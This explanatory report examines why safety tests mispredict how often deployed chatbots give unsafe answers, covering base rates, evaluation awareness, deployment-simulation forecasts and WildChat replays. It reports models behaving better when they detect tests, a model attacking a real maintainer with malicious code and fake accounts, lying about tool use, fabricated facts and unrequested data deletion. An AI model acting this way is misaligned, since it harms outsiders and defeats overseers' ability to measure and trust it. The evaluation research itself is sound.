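| Harmless | 99,900 | 0.01% | 10 |
| Total | 100,000 | 0.015% | 15 |

A harmless request is 500 times less likely than a harmful one to produce an unsafe answer, but harmless requests are 999 times as common. They therefore account for two thirds of the unsafe answers, and a test that uses only harmful requests misses all of these. Tests of over-refusal do use harmless requests, but they typically check only whether the system answered, not whether the answer was safe.

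A test can show an improvement when the rate in use has become worse. If a new version halves the acceptance rate for harmful requests to 2.5 percent but doubles the unsafe rate on harmless requests to 0.02 percent, the test shows a large improvement, but unsafe answers in use rise from 15 to about 22 per 100,000 requests.

The mix of requests can also change while the system stays the same. Requests about polling dates are rare in most months and common just before an election. A chatbot that handles them badly will have a higher unsafe rate in those weeks, but its results on a fixed test set will not change.

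### How common are sensitive conversations?

To use the formula, a developer has to know how common each kind of request is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three subjects related to mental health.

| Subject | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages | What OpenAI counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% | 0.05% | Users: explicit signs of possible planning or intent. Messages: explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent |
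| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | Possible signs of a mental health emergency |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | Signs of potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT |

The two suicide figures are defined differently, since the one for messages also covers implicit signs. The rows can't be added together, because one person may show signs of more than one problem. OpenAI describes the estimates as initial and expects they may change materially as its methods improve. Because the events are rare, false alarms could distort the estimates badly. One false alarm per 10,000 messages would produce the whole figure for messages about psychosis or mania.

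Counting users rather than messages can make the problem look larger. Out of a million people who use ChatGPT in a week, about 1,500 show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, but a random sample of 1,000 messages would most likely contain no sign of suicidal thoughts.

A bad answer in a sensitive conversation can do serious harm even though the user has not made a harmful request. For example, someone who describes suicidal thoughts may only want to talk. Such conversations therefore need their own term in the sum.

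In OpenAI's automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 fell short of the desired behaviour 9 percent of the time. Multiplying that rate by the 0.05 percent of messages gives 4.5 poor answers per 100,000 messages, which is probably too high because OpenAI chose these conversations, like those in its Production Benchmarks, for their difficulty.

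Relative improvements in a test don't exactly match those in use either. In the test on psychosis and other severe symptoms, the failure rate fell from 73 to 8 percent, a relative reduction of 89 percent. OpenAI estimates that the update reduced such failures by 65 percent in real users' conversations.

### From a test set to a finished product

Even within one subject, the wording of requests can change the rate. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) compared two versions of the same requests on eight language models. The models refused 52 percent of requests to carry out a dishonest action, but 88 percent of questions about whether the action was acceptable. Part of this difference may depend on how a judge classifies "no, that would be misconduct", which is both an answer and a kind of refusal. A test with equal numbers of both versions would show a refusal rate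 of 70 percent. If nine in ten real requests were for the action itself, the models would refuse only about 56 percent of real requests.

Stating the facts that the user wanted to hide also raised the refusal rate from 49 to 65 percent. Real users are unlikely to state facts they want to hide, so a test whose requests include them will probably understate how often a system accepts harmful requests from real users.

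Most test sets contain single requests, but the meaning of a request can depend on a long conversation before it. An ordinary question about nearby bridges becomes alarming when the user has just written about wanting to die. Partly for this reason, OpenAI built a separate set of long conversations about self-harm and suicide, and it estimates that its updated models responded reliably in over 95 percent of them.

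Operators also add system prompts that a test may leave out. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that these prompts change a model's overall willingness to refuse more than its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The prompts in the study ranged from "Be safety-first when responding" to detailed rules about which tasks to refuse and when to ask a clarifying question. A model told to put safety first will therefore probably accept fewer harmful requests, but also refuse more harmless ones, than it did in a test without that prompt.

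Tools are harder to reproduce in a test than prompts. Williams and colleagues note that an agent working on a coding task may use its tools hundreds of times, and that the results depend on files and services outside the conversation. They also note that models often misbehave after a tool unexpectedly fails. A test in which every tool works will miss those cases.

Developers keep changing a product after its release. Williams and colleagues tracked categories of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that the rate for the typical category varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. The categories with the largest changes differed more between models. OpenAI updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during the same period, so the variation can't be attributed to users alone. Whatever the cause, a rate measured at release may be wrong a month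 later.

Users' requests also change, while those in a test set stay the same. Users discover what a new model can do and give it tasks they never gave the old one. They also adapt to refusals and may tell others what worked.

Some safeguards exist only in the finished product. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had begun sending some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which it said apply safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI was also strengthening protections for teenagers and planning to let users add trusted contacts. A test that sends requests directly to one model omits these safeguards. Routing can lower the unsafe-completion rate in use. A trusted contact doesn't change what the model writes, but may prevent harm after an unsafe answer.

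### Can models tell a test from real use?

The differences so far would exist even if a model treated test requests and real requests alike. But a model may also recognise tests and behave better in them. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and models are often very good at it.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified between 98.9 and 100 percent of the transcripts from six groups of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38 percent of those from production traffic. Real conversations that it mistook for tests often involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. (Replays of real conversations looked much like production traffic to it.)

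Two of the six groups tested for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, and for reward hacking, in which it games the scoring of a task. The other four contained coding tasks and difficult questions, including problems from a mathematics competition. None of the six was a plain set of harmful requests. The model's reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious features of the format that a one-line request for a phishing email lacks, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py".

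The study therefore shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise obvious tests, but not how often it would recognise a test of refusals or whether it would then refuse more. Harmful requests from older public sets may well be recognisable, because many state their purpose bluntly. Other requests are probably much harder to recognise as tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that many of the company's traditional tests come from production traffic and don't have this problem.

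GPT-5.2 also rarely brought up the subject without being asked. Its reasoning mentioned a possible test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 26.8 percent of the scheming tests, 1.2 percent of the reward-hacking tests, and none of the tests in the other four groups. The figure for production traffic was 0.018 percent.

A model may notice that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six open models. In every model, a simple classifier could use this activity to tell test questions from real conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's replies to a set of honesty questions contained no sign that it suspected a test, and what the models wrote was only weakly related to what the classifier detected.

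The classifier may have been responding partly to format, because the tests were maths problems and other standard questions, while the real prompts came from chats. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a request's format from whether it was a test, using ordinary requests in benchmark format and test requests in a casual style. On these requests, several open models that had been fairly good at recognising tests did no better than guessing.

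### Does recognising a test change what a model refuses?

Evaluation awareness distorts a measured acceptance rate only if the model responds differently when it identifies a request as a test. Suppose a model identifies 80 percent of test requests as tests, and accepts 2 percent of the harmful requests it identifies as tests and 6 percent of the others. Its acceptance rate in the test is 2.8 percent. If it misidentifies only 5 percent of real requests as tests, its rate in use is 5.8 percent, about twice as high. But if it accepts 6 percent either way, both rates are 6 percent, even if it identifies every test request as a test.

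To test whether framing changes compliance, Nayan and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests from HarmBench to 35 open models, first as written and then with added framing. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the original requests. Compliance fell to 12.2 percent when the researchers described the situation as real, and to 13.2 percent when they told the models that a grader would assess the response.

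Telling the models about a grader made them more cautious, as one would expect if tests make models look safer. But telling them that the situation was real increased their caution slightly more. The original requests, which mentioned neither a grader nor reality, produced the highest compliance of the three. Nayan and colleagues conclude that test results are optimistic, but the comparison between the grader and reality framings doesn't support this. It is also odd for a user to insist that a situation is real, and that alone may make a model suspicious.

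Using a search for key phrases to judge responses almost hid these effects. It put compliance at 17.9 percent for the original requests and 17.3 percent for the "real" ones. Of the 140 comparisons between framings, 21 were statistically significant with a language model as the judge, compared with one with the phrase search.

A test can overstate the acceptance rate as well as understate it, because a model may comply more readily when a request seems to have no consequences. Describing the situation as hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model, though the average across all models hardly moved. In a separate experiment on a small DeepSeek model with 2,587 pairs of prompts, clear refusals dropped from 16.5 to 10.7 percent when the task was hypothetical. Compliance stayed at about 11 percent, because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. In *Do LLMs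 Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem warn that a model may also comply more readily when it notices a test and sees no real-world consequences.

A model's refusal rate may also depend on what it infers a tester is looking for. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, collected 500 replies from the open model Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they often led the model to mention a test. The model refused 34.7 percent of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6 percent when it reasoned that the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8 percent when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits.

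These figures don't show that the thought caused the refusal, because a more blatant request might prompt both. When each request counts equally, the gap between the highest and lowest figures narrows from 45 to 35 points, so differences between requests explain some of it. Even if mentioning a test caused the entire difference, it would account for only about 10 points of the 44.7 percent overall refusal rate on this set. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences about testing into the model's reasoning, but their paper contradicts itself on whether sentences about limits made the model comply more or less.

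Other experiments of this kind have had conflicting results. Zhuang and Aranguri cite research by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute on the open model Kimi K2.5, in which a sentence about being tested changed how often the model complied. Bharadwaj summarises the same research as evidence that such sentences inflate measured safety. However, a draft report by Jonnalagadda (2026) cites a study of open reasoning models in which adding or removing these sentences had limited effect.

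Removing mentions of testing from a model's reasoning may not stop it from behaving differently in tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code in a slightly different style during tests. They then removed every detectable mention of a test from the models' reasoning, and the difference in style remained. The researchers trained this habit into the models on purpose, so the result shows that models can adapt to a test without saying so, but it doesn't show that ordinary models do.

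### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026, a UK AI Security Institute cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 went wrong. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the test ran with internet access on and the cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

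Nobody had asked the model to attack an outsider, so this failure counts under legitimate requests in the sum over kinds of request. A test of how often the model refuses harmful requests would not have detected it.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated persona, so it may have misbehaved because it took a real person for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident. On long tasks, a model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers applied up to 16 edits to that summary, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue, while a simulator generated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the outside world.

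The edits changed Mythos 5's answers about the attack but not its behavior. After about four edits on average, it usually said, when the researchers asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run they observed. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack worked much better, though it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Of the six other models compared, all but Opus 5.5 also often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that this would harm real people.

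The edits should have reduced the attacks if the main cause had been a belief that nobody real was involved. Järviniemi and colleagues instead suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model favours conclusions that let it finish its task. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found pointed towards a simulated maintainer.

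The replay was a simulation, so the model may not have fully treated the edits as real. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it too often identified the setting as artificial. The results also come from cybersecurity exercises with filters switched off, so they don't give a rate for harmful requests to an ordinary chatbot.

In a larger experiment with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 1 percent, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test, whereas Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. Tests may still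 make the newer models look safer than they are, although the replay gives little support for a simple version of this worry in Mythos 5.

GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of runs, but in 89 percent it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. A developer could dismiss such attacks as harmless because the model had identified the setting as fake. Järviniemi and colleagues instead recommend treating them as important evidence of a failure, because Mythos 5 had also concluded that its target was simulated when the target was a real person.

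## How well have tests before release predicted rates in use?

A developer can check whether a test predicts failures in use by writing down a forecast, releasing the model and comparing the forecast with what happens. Williams and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in the spring of 2026. Their method, which they call deployment simulation, had the model continue real conversations instead of answering test requests. The forecasts were fairly good at identifying which failures would become much more or less common, but overall they were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail just as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

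### Replaying real conversations

Suppose that a user asked GPT-5.2 for a diet plan and, a few messages later, for a lower calorie target. The researchers keep the conversation up to that last message, delete GPT-5.2's answer and have GPT-5.4 write a new one. They do this for a large random sample of conversations, in five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
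2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for every known kind of misbehaviour, and count how often each one occurs in the replies. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, grade the new model's real conversations with the same instructions and compare the rates.

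The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and the rest with three earlier models. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out ChatGPT Enterprise, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, OpenAI staff, the coding tool Codex, and the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their products. Some people may choose a temporary chat to ask something sensitive, so failure rates there could differ.

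The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven involved producing disallowed content, such as hate, graphic violence and unsafe answers about self-harm. The other nine mostly involved dishonesty, such as inventing search results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 graded the replies. Each rate is a share of all replies, so it also depends on what users ask.

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, before its release. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered revised forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so they couldn't have fitted the revised forecasts to the outcomes. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they worked out afterwards what replay would have predicted.

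### Which failures became more or less common?

The study compares replay with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of real prompts on which earlier models had failed. The comparison covers nine kinds of disallowed content in three releases, or 27 cases. If a new model did worse than its predecessor on these prompts, the researchers took that as a forecast that the failure would become more common in use. The counts below follow from the study's figures for each category.

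| Cases | Replay right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in use changed at least 1.5-fold (13 cases) | 12 | 7 |
| The same, without extremism (10 cases) | 9 | 7 |
| Rate in use changed less (14 cases) | 8 | 9 |

Replay was clearly better than Challenging Prompts at predicting large changes. Its only error on these was predicting that sexual content would become less common in GPT-5.2. The rate instead rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies, and Challenging Prompts got this wrong too. On small changes, neither method was much better than chance.

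The gap between 12 and 7 is weaker evidence for replay than it appears. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where no model failed on any of the prompts. The set therefore predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Replay correctly predicted five large changes that Challenging Prompts missed, and missed none that Challenging Prompts got right. If the 13 cases were independent, a split that uneven would happen by chance about 6 percent of the time. They probably aren't, because the same categories recur from one release to the next.

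A developer also can't know in advance which rates will change a lot, only which changes replay predicts to be large. Based on the study's published rates, replay predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them. Challenging Prompts got the direction right in 6 of the same 12. This is still good evidence for replay, but a developer who relied on it would have been wrong about the direction of one in six predicted large changes.

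The key points at the top of The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* include the 92 percent figure (12 out of 13) but omit that it applies only to large changes. Across all 20 behaviours, including those that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, replay was right for 84 percent of large changes.

### How close were the forecast rates?

Predicting a rate is harder than predicting a direction. The table shows seven of the 20 behaviours, in replies per 100,000.

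| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and replay predicted the increase almost exactly. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, at 21 times the predicted rate.

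OpenAI reports that forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000, the forecast was typically about 15 or about 7. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

A correlation that high is easy to achieve, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so almost any sensible forecast will rank them roughly correctly. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

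In their main preregistered test, Williams and colleagues examined whether replay would forecast better than this simple assumption that nothing changes. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of failures that occurred. Replay did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), so the test gives no evidence of an overall gain.

A few common behaviours largely decided this result, because the score gives them the most weight. Replay gained a great deal on lying about tools and lost slightly more on fabricated facts. Without fabricated facts, replay would have had the better average. The grading of that category is also doubtful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that its judge for fabricated facts has relatively low precision, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) suggests that removing personal details from conversations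 may cause false alarms in this category.

Williams and colleagues point out that replay gave a closer forecast than the simple assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. But selecting those behaviours puts the simple assumption at a disadvantage, because it is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 on each of them. Replay was closer for only three of the nine behaviours that changed less. The result for the 11 behaviours still has some practical value, because developers mostly want warning of large changes, and assuming no change can never provide it.

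The second registered test compared replay with rates estimated from Challenging Prompts. Its result depends on which version of the forecasts is used.

| Version | Replay against the previous model's rates | Replay against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | better on 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | better on 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| April 20, revised | better on 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | better on 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
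| Final, after corrections | better on 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | better on 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The researchers corrected two mistakes after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmation. One mistake was in the estimates from Challenging Prompts, and the other was copying GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Each correction made their own method look worse, which is a good reason to trust their account. Only the first row shows what OpenAI could have known before the release, and in that row replay didn't significantly beat either alternative.

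### Where the errors came from

A replay can mispredict rates in use if its environment differs from the real one, for example if a search tool behaves differently than it does in ChatGPT, or if users bring different conversations to the new model than they brought to the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Those conversations have the right mix, so any remaining gap between the replay and real use comes from the environment. The difference between the results of replaying GPT-5.4's conversations and replaying GPT-5.2's shows the effect of the mix.

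The two errors multiply, and they can partly cancel. Suppose the real rate is 30 per 100,000, but an unfaithful environment halves the measured rate to 15 when the model replays its own conversations. Suppose also that the older conversations used for the forecast contain more risky requests, which raises the measured rate to 20. The forecast is then too low by a factor of 1.5, whereas the environment alone would have made it too low by a factor of 2.

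In the study, the test environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error in predicting calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software than ChatGPT uses, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because repairing software is easier than predicting what users will ask.

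The GPT-5.6 card gives some evidence of improvement. When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations, the typical error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance. These figures include only the error from the environment, so a forecast for a new model would also have error from a changed mix.

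The changed mix may have mattered little here because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well replay would work for a model that can do something quite new. They drew conversations from their whole sampling period for GPT-5.2, and now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

### Did the models notice the replay?

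Replayed conversations have few of the features that reveal a test, because real users wrote the messages. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ones. Its reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in 0.007 percent of replays and 0.018 percent of real conversations. It reasoned about how it might be graded or monitored in 0.076 percent of replays and 0.12 percent of real conversations.

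All three rates are slightly lower in replay than in real use. A comment on Williams and colleagues' forum post suggests that models tend to raise the possibility of a test when a tool fails or something else unexpected happens, such as a file changing after the model last read it. If such events are less common in replay, models would have less reason to raise that possibility.

Agents that write code are harder to replay convincingly. The researchers can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, so a second model makes up the results of its tool calls. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, they showed GPT-5.4 a real session and a replayed one and asked it to pick the real one. At first it mistook the replay for the real session only 11.6 percent of the time. That rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, once the second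 model could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, records of earlier tool calls and read-only versions of network services. The original session helps least when the new model takes a different path from the old one, which is also when a new kind of failure seems most likely.

Later results for coding agents are less reassuring. OpenAI reports in its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original sessions. Several models produced those original sessions, so Astra may mention tests more often in any setting. OpenAI considers it more informative that a judge picked Astra's replay over the real session 42.6 percent of the time. It also found that reasoning about grading and monitoring was almost equally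 common in replay and in real use. Still, the close match that Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT may not hold for newer models that work as agents.

Astra's awareness of being tested doesn't seem to explain its better results in the replay, at least where it stated that awareness. It received 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol across all tasks, and about 57 percent fewer on tasks where neither model mentioned a test. But OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over what appears in its written reasoning, so not mentioning a test is weaker evidence of being unaware of one for Astra than for earlier models.

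### What an accurate forecast can miss

The same grader scored the forecasts and the outcomes, so comparing them can't reveal errors that affect both. If 10 replies in 100,000 are really unsafe and the grader wrongly flags another 20, the forecast and the outcome will both be about 30. The forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is a third of that. If the new model doubles the true rate to 20, the measured rate rises only from 30 to 40, a 1.3-fold increase that is too small for the group of large changes. A grader that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 20,000 could account for all of GPT-5.4's measured rate for extremism, 4.6 per 100,000.

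OpenAI has already run into this kind of error. GPT-5.5 scored worse than GPT-5.4 on Challenging Prompts about hate, and OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows. A grader that made this mistake in a replay would probably repeat it on real traffic after the release, so the forecast would appear accurate. People would have to label a sample of the replies by hand to catch such errors.

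The forecasts also cover only the model. According to the GPT-5.5 card, the simulated rates leave out OpenAI's other safety layers, so rates in the finished product should be lower.

Each replay tests only one reply from the new model. The old model wrote the earlier answers in the conversation, so the replay misses the effects of the new model's own earlier mistakes and of the user's reactions to it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates. But some harms build up over a conversation, and one of them, encouraging emotional reliance, was three times as common in use as forecast. A test environment that didn't match real use could also explain that underestimate.

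Replay can't measure very rare failures either. OpenAI doesn't expect it to work for behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Even above that limit, the forecasts rest on few cases. The forecast for extremism was 1.3 per 100,000, which is two or three cases in a sample of 200,000 replies.

The third step, the search for new kinds of misbehaviour, has had one real success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in a replay that their search would have detected it before the release. But they ran the replay afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence of how well the search finds rarer problems.

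OpenAI studied its own models with its own private data. The registered forecasts are public, which limits how far the researchers could adjust their claims afterwards, and the researchers also disclosed corrections that weakened their case. But outsiders can't draw a new sample of the conversations or grade them again. Public chats can partly replace the private data, but with larger errors.

### What this means for adversarial tests

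OpenAI never meant Challenging Prompts to estimate how often a model fails in use. To get a forecast from the set anyway, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category:

log(rate in use) = α × log(failure rate on Challenging Prompts) + β

The estimates of α and β come from only three earlier models, so a single unusual model could change the line considerably. The method also becomes unreliable when a model stops failing on the prompts. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the method forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and replay had predicted 12.0. Non-violent wrongdoing, extremism and sexual content together account for nearly all of replay's advantage in the final comparison. The p-value of 0.047 therefore mostly reflects how poorly the converted rates did in those three categories.

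The study gives developers a reason not to assume that failure rates in everyday use will change in the same way as those on adversarial prompts. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the failure rate on adversarial prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1 to 2.9 percent, while the rate in use fell by more than a third. These prompts can't show how often users make each kind of request, or how the model handles the many requests that earlier models already answered safely.

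Test sets made up of difficult or dangerous requests are still useful for their original purpose, finding out how a model responds to such requests. If one kind of request about weapons makes up one in a million messages, a replay of a million conversations will contain about one example. A tester can write 500 of them and learn how the model responds, though not how often users make such requests. OpenAI describes simulation as an addition to adversarial tests and red-teaming, not a replacement.

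### Forecasts in later system cards

Readers can check a forecast only if the developer later publishes the outcome, and OpenAI has had trouble doing this. The GPT-5.5 card, published in April 2026, gave simulated rates but described the method as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. By July, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison with GPT-5.5's real rates infeasible. It promised to prioritize such comparisons in future cards.

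The harassment forecasts show how much a change in measurement can alter a predicted rate. The GPT-5.5 card predicted that about 56 in 100,000 replies would break the harassment policy, and the GPT-5.6 card predicted 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet the GPT-5.6 card reports no significant difference in harassment between the two models when OpenAI simulated both in the same way. Most of the apparent drop must therefore come from changes in how OpenAI simulates or grades the replies.

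The GPT-5.6 card compares two simulations, which removes errors that affect both models equally. From this comparison, OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40 percent, from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies, and that bad answers about mental health would fall by roughly 40 percent. It counted a change as significant at the 10 percent level and didn't correct for the number of categories. With ten categories and no real changes, an average of one category would appear significant by chance.

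OpenAI also forecast that Sol, when used as a coding agent by its own staff, would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI monitored real internal use, it found increases close to those it had forecast. This match supports the method, but less strongly than a blind forecast would, because some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of Sol that staff were already using.

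The Astra card also includes a simulation of internal coding work. On 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. For disallowed content in ChatGPT, however, OpenAI went back to reporting Challenging Prompts without a simulated forecast. The model safety sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, do the same.

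## Can outsiders measure rates in use without private logs?

Deployment simulation needs a large random sample of real conversations, which normally only the developer has. Outside researchers, journalists and governments have to use conversations that people agreed to publish, test the live products themselves, or gather evidence from users and from inside the companies. Published conversations come closest to giving a rate, and OpenAI has checked how well they predict its own figures.

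### Who is in WildChat?

WildChat contains about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to the models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, if they agreed to have their chats collected anonymously (*WildChat*, 2024). Fewer than half of the conversations (478,498 of 1,039,785) are in English, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026).

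The offer attracted an unusual group of people. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared users in a later, larger release of WildChat with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among people who were active on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up about 22 percent of conversations in WildChat and 3.5 percent in Copilot, programming 14.5 and 5.1 percent, and travel 0.6 and 3.2 percent. Overall, WildChat users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Copilot is attached to a search engine, so its users may not be typical of ChatGPT users either, but WildChat clearly has too few people who occasionally ask a chatbot everyday questions. *WildVis* (2024), which mapped WildChat's topics, also found a distinct cluster of conversations about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

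People who want to talk about suicidal thoughts or plan a fraud are probably missing too, because they have good reason not to do so on a site that publishes the conversation. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) raises the same concern about sensitive uses. In its WildChat sample for OpenAI, about 67 percent of conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting. WildChat therefore has few of the long conversations in which emotional reliance might develop, and hardly any tasks for agents.

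The later release runs to July 2025, but Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes of automated traffic in its later months, with many prompts that fill in the same template for jobs such as translation. They left out everything from September 2024 onwards. A researcher who wants newer conversations would have to filter out the templated prompts first.

### How well does WildChat predict rates in ChatGPT?

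The replies in WildChat come from models that are long out of date. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* uses 100,000 of its conversations to study how those models failed, and leaves out those marked as adversarial or explicit. To learn about a current model, a researcher can instead keep the user's messages and have that model write the last reply, as in deployment simulation.

OpenAI published two checks of this approach in June 2026. Williams and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in their paper, and Sheahan and Carroll's blog post adds o3 and GPT-5. For both, the researchers replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with each model and compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

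In the paper, predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. (Both averages are higher than the typical factor of 1.5 given earlier for private data, presumably because a few large misses pull them up.)

WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9 percent of comparisons. This is clearly better than guessing, but an outsider relying on it would pick the wrong model more than a third of the time. Replaying private data gave the right direction of change in 20 of 27 cases (74 percent) of disallowed content. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 27 cases cover fewer behaviours and only successive releases.

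In the blog post, 95 percent of individual predictions across five models were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider who measures 12 failures per 100,000 replies should therefore allow for a real rate between about 1 and 130 per 100,000. That is precise enough to tell common failures from rare ones, since the rates in the study span four orders of magnitude, but not to tell whether a new version is 30 percent safer than the old one.

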